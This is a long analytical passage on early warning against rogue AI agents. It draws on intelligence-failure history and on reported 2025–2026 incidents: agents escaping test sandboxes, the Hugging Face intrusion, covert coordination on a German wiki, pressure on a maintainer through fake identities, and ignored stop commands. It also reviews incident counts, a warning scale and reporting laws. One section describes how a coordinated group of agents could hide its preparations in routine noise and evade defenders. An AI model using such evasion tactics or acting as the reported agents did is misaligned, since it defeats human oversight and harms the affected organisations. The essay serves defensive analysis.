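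### Taiwan: a baseline that keeps rising

The same problem now exists around Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said that one Chinese summer exercise had grown from one brigade in 2021 to six in 2022 and 42 in 2024 (Defense One, 2025). The 2024 exercise also included 150 naval vessels and 200 amphibious assault craft, and troops practised getting past obstacles on the shore and moving inland to fight in cities.

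The exercises have kept changing. According to Taiwan Security Monitor, Justice Mission-2025, held at the year's end, brought live fire closer to Taiwan than any earlier drill and was the first joint exercise to include a Type 075, a large ship for landing troops. Taiwan's military responded by raising its alert level and opening an emergency operations centre.

Paparo has said that the "fig leaf of an exercise" could disguise preparations for an attack, and Taipei Times (2025) quotes him as saying that daily activity is already close to the point where it could. In 2021, an assembly of 42 brigades would have looked like an invasion force. Now there is a precedent for one that size, and a real attack would be a proportionally smaller step up from the largest exercise.

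China may not intend the drills to condition anyone. Its defence ministry calls them a warning to supporters of Taiwanese independence, and they also give crews experience. But they affect observers the same way whatever the motive. Taiwan learns from each exercise how Chinese forces operate, while Chinese officers learn how Taiwan reacts, and it is not obvious which side learns more. Paparo thinks AI would be "a very effective tool" for picking out the signs of a real attack. Ship counts will become less informative every year, so, judging from Ukraine, such a tool would need to look for supplies and medical preparations that an exercise doesn't require.

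### Are such failures inevitable?

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous before an attack, analysts have mixed feelings about their own judgements, and reforms meant to prevent a repeat of the last failure decay. He thought that failed warnings were mainly caused by the psychology of leaders, which no reorganisation could correct.

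Israel ran something close to a test of whether institutional dissent prevents surprise. After 1973 the Agranat Commission recommended giving dissenting opinions more room, and military intelligence gained a unit to challenge the prevailing view. The head of that unit reportedly issued four warnings in the three weeks before 7 October 2023, but they changed nothing. People whose job is to disagree will usually be wrong, so colleagues learn to listen politely without acting on their warnings. Stein (2024) likewise concludes that no technical or organisational change can fix the political causes of surprise.

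Dahl is more hopeful because he also studied attacks that failed. He found that defenders stopped them when they obtained precise tactical intelligence and the people in charge were willing to act on it, and rarely through imaginative analysis of scattered clues. In 1993, for example, American officials prevented a planned attack on New York because they had specific information and the World Trade Center bombing earlier that year had convinced them that the danger was real.

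That example and Midway seem to count against the optimists' view of endemic rogue AI, because in both cases a disaster had made leaders receptive. In Israel, a long run of minor incidents only confirmed what leaders already thought. Dahl's evidence has limits, though. Reinhold finds several of Dahl's shorter case studies thin, and notes that the one on 1973 examines only the American failure, not the Israeli one. Comparing failed with successful attacks also misses those that attackers quietly abandoned, as Hamas may have done at Passover. Attackers may abandon such plans more because of general readiness than because of precise intelligence.

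The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Betts is right if he means that no system will succeed every time. A system with a 90% chance of catching each threat has only about a 35% chance of catching ten in a row. Dahl is concerned with improving the odds of catching any particular attack. Jericho Wall fits both accounts. It described a precise method but gave no date, so it fell short of the tactical warning Dahl asks for. The leaders who might have tried to find out the date were the kind of leaders Betts describes.

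Copple concludes from this that governments should stop making plans that need unambiguous warning before anyone acts. Wohlstetter had reached much the same conclusion, writing that plans must work without certainty.

### What a coordinated AI threat could do with the noise

A coordinated group of rogue agents could do what Egypt did. Suppose that in any month there is a one-in-1,000 chance that such a group is about to attack water utilities, and that it always collects their maintenance schedules first. If harmless agents also collect schedules on a large scale in one month out of a hundred, the chance of an attack after a wave of collecting is about 9%, which would justify an urgent investigation. But if the group openly sets off a wave every month, the chance after each wave is only 0.1%, the same as defenders would have assumed without seeing it. In the model of noise and skill, this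 lowers d′ instead of raising the number of events, so hiring more analysts to look at schedule collection would not help.

If independent agents went after the same files for their own purposes, defenders would get used to such attempts, and the group might be able to wait instead of staging any itself. It could also pass for an ordinary replicator, much as the SolarWinds intruders passed for normal software.

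Egyptian soldiers went home after each exercise, but rogue agents would lose copies in each rehearsal. Technicians would wipe many of the copies and send some to a laboratory, so each rehearsal would risk revealing the group's real purpose.

In another way, though, agents could hide their preparations more easily. Russia had to move food, ammunition and hospitals to the border, and the expense revealed its plans. Copying a file costs almost nothing. Defenders would have to find a step that, like moving a field hospital, is expensive or risky and serves no purpose except in an attack. Testing a command on a working pump might qualify. So might leaving hundreds of copies idle for weeks, since an ordinary replicator would use that computing time to spread.

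Even defenders who captured the whole plan might not believe it. Language models write fiction readily, and captured agents' notes would probably contain many grand schemes that no agent could carry out. An analyst who had read two hundred of them would have good reason to dismiss the next one as imaginary. Defenders would do better to use the Israeli sergeant's method than to judge whether a plan sounds plausible. She checked the plan against what Hamas had been practising, and defenders could check whether any agents had rehearsed the steps in the notes.

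Independent rogue agents could also work against a coordinated group, an effect with no close parallel in the attacks on Pearl Harbor or the Suez Canal. They would compete with the group for the same poorly protected machines, and a clumsy one could cause problems that led a technician to investigate. Suppose a group held 500 machines, technicians came to remove an ordinary replicator from one in five of them, and one technician in ten noticed the second agent. Defenders would find about ten of the group's copies by accident. Without constant low-level rogue activity, nobody would have had a reason to inspect those machines. Independent agents might also read the group's notes and leave records of them, or reveal what they had seen when investigators questioned them. Nobody knows how often this would happen, and agents running on the same underlying model might join the group instead.

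A group that understood this would avoid crowded machines or drive the other agents out. It might even report them to defenders, as Hamas reportedly informed on Islamic Jihad, and so appear harmless while keeping everyone busy. But removing the other agents would leave its own trace. If utilities in one region normally reported forty replicators a month and the number fell to four with no new defence to explain it, somebody should ask what had removed the rest. Defenders can notice unusual quiet only where there is normally activity. They also have to question it, which the naval intelligence officer in Hawaii did not do when the Japanese carriers fell silent.

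Whether defenders acted on a warning would still often depend on how disruptive the precaution was. Israel in 1973 and Ukraine in 2022 both put off calling up reservists until almost the last moment, and a utility manager would similarly hesitate to switch the pumps to manual control. Utilities could make the switch less disruptive by practising manual operation for a day at a time on irregular dates, so that acting on weak evidence would be only an inconvenience. With such practice, a real switch would also reveal less to a watching group about what defenders had discovered. If no attack followed, the national centre would do well to record the warning as unresolved, because it might have been a false alarm or might have made the group wait.

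## What AI incidents since 2025 have done to monitoring so far

The incidents involving AI agents since 2025 are the only direct evidence of how defenders respond to misbehaving AI, since cybercrime, epidemics and surprise attacks are only comparisons. Usually an agent misbehaved while working for somebody or during a test, and the people in charge could still switch it off. Most of the incidents did not involve rogue AI in the sense of a self-sustaining population, so they are better evidence of how well people monitor AI agents today than of how people would live with rogue ones for years.

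### The Loss of Control Observatory

The largest public count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs with funding from AISI. According to *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), the Observatory uses software to search for posts on X that mention an AI system alongside words for deceptive behaviour or expressions of shock. It keeps only posts with an image or a link to a chatbot conversation, because a screenshot of what an agent did is better evidence than a complaint about it.

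A cheap language model then discards clearly irrelevant posts, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the rest from 0 to 9. A post counts if it scores at least 5, which requires clear evidence that the AI acted covertly or against the user's wishes, and that an ordinary error would explain the behaviour less well. In a trial on 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly more closely than the experts agreed with each other.

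Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the search collected 3.39 million posts. The first model let through 183,420 of them, and 895 of those scored 5 or more. After the researchers merged duplicates, 698 separate incidents remained, about one for every 4,900 posts collected.

Nearly three-quarters of the 698 incidents had the lowest qualifying score, and only one scored 8. In that case, a volunteer who maintains a widely used programming library rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. In a more typical case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Another agent lost access to a chat service and took over a second agent's account to keep posting. Most of the harm was limited or easy to undo.

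The count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject does not seem to explain the whole rise. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that companies released several popular agents during those months, that more people were using them, and that users may have begun posting better evidence. The Observatory does not have the total number of tasks that agents performed, so it cannot work out whether each agent had become more likely to misbehave.

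Later figures make the trend harder to read. The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, 94% more than in June, according to 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) described July as a record. But July's average of about ten incidents a day was about the same as in the month ending on 12 March, and the 94% rise implies only about 158 incidents in June. If the Observatory counted in the same way throughout, incidents roughly halved by June and then roughly doubled in July. AI break-ins were also in the news in July, which may have prompted more people to post. A campaign that added thirty incidents a month would not be detectable in monthly counts that vary this much for unknown reasons.

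Shaffer Shane and colleagues nevertheless make a good case for tracking minor incidents. They compare it to reporting near misses in aviation, which can reveal a weakness before it causes a crash. If agents ignored instructions or acquired unnecessary access more often each month, defenders could expect serious cases to become more likely. If agents became more skilful at concealing their actions, defenders could also learn that users would soon be unable to detect the concealment.

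The Observatory's main weakness is that its figures depend on somebody noticing an incident, recognising that it matters and posting about it on X. Software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, Eastern Eye reports, so incidents involving agents used in hospitals or schools are probably undercounted. If agents learned to hide their misbehaviour from users, the count would fall while the danger grew. Agents that work without a user watching would hardly appear at all.

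Even so, the Observatory, like the network telescopes before it, is the kind of sensor that optimists expect people to build when incidents are constant. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports, captured only a small fraction of the incidents the Observatory found.

### Monitoring that was missing when it mattered

The incidents METR has collected suggest that detection should still be fairly easy. By June 2026, its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch every case on the list if companies applied it.

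Of the cases on the list, 18 came from METR's own tests, 21 from Anthropic's published reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous. The list is therefore not a sample of everything that agents do. The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI may reflect how much each publishes, and METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

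In the summer of 2026, several incidents showed that routine monitoring was often absent. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that it had found and contained an autonomous agent in its systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that the intrusion involved about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, and that Hugging Face detected it largely with its own AI-based defences. On 21 July, Hugging Face and OpenAI jointly attributed the attack to two OpenAI models, which had broken out of an isolated test environment.

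The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence so far that existing defences can catch a rogue agent. But the warning was only tactical, because it came after the agents had reached a production database. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Hugging Face was an unusual target because it is an AI company that uses AI to defend itself. Other organisations might have taken longer to notice the same intrusion, or missed it entirely.

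OpenAI was better placed than Hugging Face to detect the attack but took longer to do so. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI discovered it on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had collaborated on planning the hack in early May. It also said that the flaw in the test environment was not new, and that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. Those attempts were near misses of the kind that the Observatory's researchers want to track. Even if someone at OpenAI recognised them as a warning, the company did not stop the attack.

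The shock led Anthropic to review its own records later in July. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six, about one in 23,500, in which Claude models had reached the open internet and entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest was in April. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the test environment had left a live connection. In one case, Claude noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, but decided that the setting was staged and carried on. It published a software package that then ran on fifteen computers belonging to people with no connection to the test.

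AISI's own test that July also went wrong, though AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' safeguards against misuse. In August it reported 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 of them by a Claude Mythos 5 agent. In the most serious, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and pressured its maintainer using fake identities it had created. The maintainer recognised the attempt and refused the code.

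The Institute for Security and Technology found that none of the three organisations running the models had real-time monitoring in place. This is especially awkward for AISI, which exists to study such risks and funds the Observatory. The failure was in collection, the first step of warning. Analysts had no alarms to ignore, so the gap does not support the pessimists' account of tired analysts ignoring familiar ones.

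The companies tightened their controls after the summer, but outside reviewers still doubted how much the companies could detect. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk had been low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public version led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. In December, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) similarly argued that the ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace with what AI can do.

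### The agents that a moderator took for spam

From late May 2026, agents used a largely dormant German wiki for programmers as a shared message board. They stayed active for about six weeks by Willison's dates, or roughly two months according to Fortune (2026). A human moderator noticed the new pages on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. Most of the activity came later, including about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June.

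Outsiders worked out what the pages were only in late August. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), a small group of researchers found the pages while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. The researchers recognised the agents by the inhuman speed of their edits and their intense focus on the kind of technical problems AI companies use in tests. About half the agents had also signed with names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks without disclosing it.

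The moderator deleted the rogue agents without reporting them, much as a technician might wipe two television boxes and tell nobody about the files on them. Rogue agents were too new for him to have grown used to them, but he was used to spam and took them for that. The first Ebola cases in Guinea were similarly mistaken for cholera and Lassa fever, which were already familiar there. If rogue agents had been common, the moderator might have recognised them and known where to send a report, but he might also have deleted them even faster.

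People found more rogue agent activity once they knew what to look for. Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) described further discoveries five days after the first report. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) put the number of sites at 14 or more, found by volunteers who called themselves Swarmchasers. Most sites held only a few posts, and much of the activity remained unconfirmed. The volunteers could read the messages but usually could not tell which company's agents had written them.

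Reuters later reported that many of the sites were obscure, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008 and a hobbyist site about text editing software. Probably nobody was watching these sites, and a search for agents on popular websites would have missed them.

AI companies found old cases in the same way. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's incident, developers quickly identified similar ones at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. In each search, the evidence was already in a log or on a public page, and a shock gave people a reason to examine it. This counts against the idea that a steady flow of incidents is enough to teach defenders to look. It also supports keeping records of apparently routine activity, because investigators can't search deleted logs.

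Learning from the incidents has been harder than finding them. OpenAI let two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that the three spent a total of six days at the company. The Institute for Security and Technology stresses that METR agreed to answer specific questions, not to look for every underlying cause. Four people told Reuters that people inside OpenAI who tried to widen the company's own inquiry met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged the investigation.

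### From too few reports to too many

By late September, the main problem had begun to shift from failing to notice incidents to sorting through them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. At an hour each, 20,000 episodes would take one investigator about ten years. The companies could use AI to sort the episodes, but they would then depend on models much like those under investigation.

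Public totals are far smaller and measure different things. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had listed 30 incidents since 2022.

| Count | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations at AI companies | Tens of thousands, September 2026 | Episodes of unexpected behaviour |
| Loss of Control Observatory | 1,664, August 2026 | Misbehaviour that users posted on X |
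| METR's list | 44, June 2026 | Selected cases of agents acting against users' intentions |
| Vienna database | 30, October 2026 | Incidents such as deleted files, intrusions and interference with shutdown |

Each of these totals could be right, depending on what counts as one incident. Mawson also reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents had uploaded users' images to outside platforms. One database could reasonably record these as a single incident and another as 53. But a baseline is useful only if everyone counts the same thing. In late 2026, an official who asked how many incidents were normal could get an answer anywhere from a few dozen to tens of thousands.

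Automatic record-keeping has also introduced errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries, which has at least three entries for the German wiki takeover. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the episode to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. A third, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the episode with the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI says was unrelated. The monitor also has an entry for the Observatory's July total, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). An analyst who relied on these entries could mistake one takeover for several spread over three years.

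Some researchers are trying to improve the data. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models' classifications of incident reports with those of expert reviewers. Such checks matter more as the number of reports grows, because people will read a smaller share of them.

There is little evidence yet that repeated incidents have made people indifferent. In his newsletter *Import AI 472* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggested in September that agent escapes might be "the new normal", but he also wrote that agents inventing their own ways to communicate was among the things that worried him most about the recent incidents. Officials were still reacting strongly. A congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing after the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general subpoenaed the company in September, and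 more than 20 state attorneys general called on Congress to regulate. But only a few months had passed, and the habituation pessimists describe could take years.

### A warning scale that could get stuck

A public warning scale is meant to make a confusing stream of incidents easier to act on. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposed one for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Its method comes from intelligence agencies, which list the signs of an approaching threat in advance and watch for them. The seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal the designers did not intend, and a gradual drift in behaviour. The scale has six levels based on these signs.

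| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated or sporadic incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, two or more signs in the same system, or signs that grow in frequency, sophistication or coordination |
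| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use, with three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and undermine safety measures |
| 5, emergency | Controls have broken down, corrections do not work and harm is widespread, or a system has pursued its own goals with effects that spread through critical infrastructure |

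Endemic rogue AI could keep this scale at level 3 or 4 permanently. Ordinary replicators on television boxes, for example, would be widespread and take computing power without permission, and many would hide and resist removal. That would be three signs in one case, with some measurable harm in wasted electricity and technicians' time. An official who thought the harm too small for level 4 would still have to choose level 3, because the incidents would follow a consistent pattern.

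The descriptions include no condition for lowering the level. They also set no period for counting incidents and do not compare the count with what is normal. By the time a coordinated group began collecting water utilities' maintenance schedules, the scale might already have been at level 4 for years. The next level, 5, describes a failure of control that has already happened. Level 3 does mention coordination, but it also mentions frequency, so a rise in harmless incidents could affect the level in the same way as the first signs of a campaign.

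A scale stuck at level 4 could still be accurate. Utilities could use it to see that they needed strong everyday protection, but not to see when the danger had changed. For strategic warning, officials would need a second measure that tracked departures from the baseline, such as agents in different places collecting the same kind of file. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recognise part of this timing problem, warning that dangerous systems may already be in widespread use by level 4.

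The first reading showed how much applying the scale depends on judgement. On 6 August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology placed the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI incidents at level 2, because they had affected real systems and all involved unauthorised acquisition of resources. But its analysis also found manipulation and deception in the AISI case. Two signs in one system are enough for level 3, and three in one case are among the conditions for level 4.

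The Observatory's counts also seem to support a rating above level 2. By March it had recorded 698 incidents in real use, including repeated cases in which coding agents from different companies changed files or published code against instructions. That looks more like a consistent pattern than isolated events. However, the Institute for Security and Technology was rating three incidents rather than the state of the world, and many of the Observatory's cases may have been malfunctions. Both organisations could defend their conclusions, because the scale does not say how many incidents count as "isolated" or "widespread".

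There is also no settled plan for what to do when the level rises. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. A utility manager who saw the scale move from 3 to 4 would still have to decide alone whether to disconnect the pumps.

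### Who has to report, and how soon

By December 2026, a few governments required AI developers to report serious incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) summarises most of the rules.

| Jurisdiction | Status | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | 72 hours |
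| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | 72 hours |
| European Union, AI Act | In force | Without undue delay; Shaffer Shane and colleagues give a range of 2 to 15 days |
| United States, federal | No law clearly requires reports of breakouts | None |

These rules would give regulators very little information about endemic activity. The three American states use essentially the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it. The EU's definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, so it may not cover the Hugging Face attack. Non-binding guidance from the European Commission includes cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office anyway, and the office judged the disclosure insufficient.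 Fischer and Presta write that the office opened an investigation, but Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic were only planned.

California's 24-hour deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so one that monitored its agents poorly could comply with the law and still miss months of activity. Anthropic's earliest intrusion took place in April, about three months before the company found it.

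Without a clear duty to disclose incidents, companies have also been slow to tell those affected. OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, before it told the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

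The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and California enacted its law in September 2025, before the Observatory's first count and well before the summer's break-ins. Lawmakers were acting mainly on what they expected AI to do. Later changes responded to particular incidents. OpenAI published a report on the Hugging Face attack and let in outside investigators, and after the German wiki was discovered, it promised a framework for disclosing similar events. At the end of September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord committing them to four layers of controls and audits. This timing fits neither the optimists' account nor the simple view that shocks produce rules.

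The Observatory's monthly counts seem to have had much less influence than the break-ins. The Observatory called on companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents when it published its July figures, but the changes that followed are easier to connect with the break-ins. The Morris worm had a similar effect in 1988. AI monitoring is too new to show whether a steady count of incidents can keep new institutions going, as CERT's caseload did.

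Arrangements for sharing information are also at an early stage. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. In July of that year, the US government proposed an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, like those that banks and utilities use. Existing cyber defence bodies have also started to cover AI incidents. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, included Anthropic's three intrusions in a monthly briefing alongside ordinary espionage and crime. The briefing reaches people who already know how to respond to intruders, but AI incidents are only one of many topics in it that need their attention.

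A self-sustaining rogue population could fall outside most of these arrangements. Reporting duties apply to developers of the most advanced models, but a replicator would probably run on an open-weight model. That model's developer might never learn of the copies, and the owner of an infected television box would have no duty to report them. Matias and Zhang argue for independent incident reporting that covers open models and agents, citing the experimental worm that ran on a publicly available model. Until such a system exists, defenders will know less about agents that nobody controls than about those that companies can still switch off.
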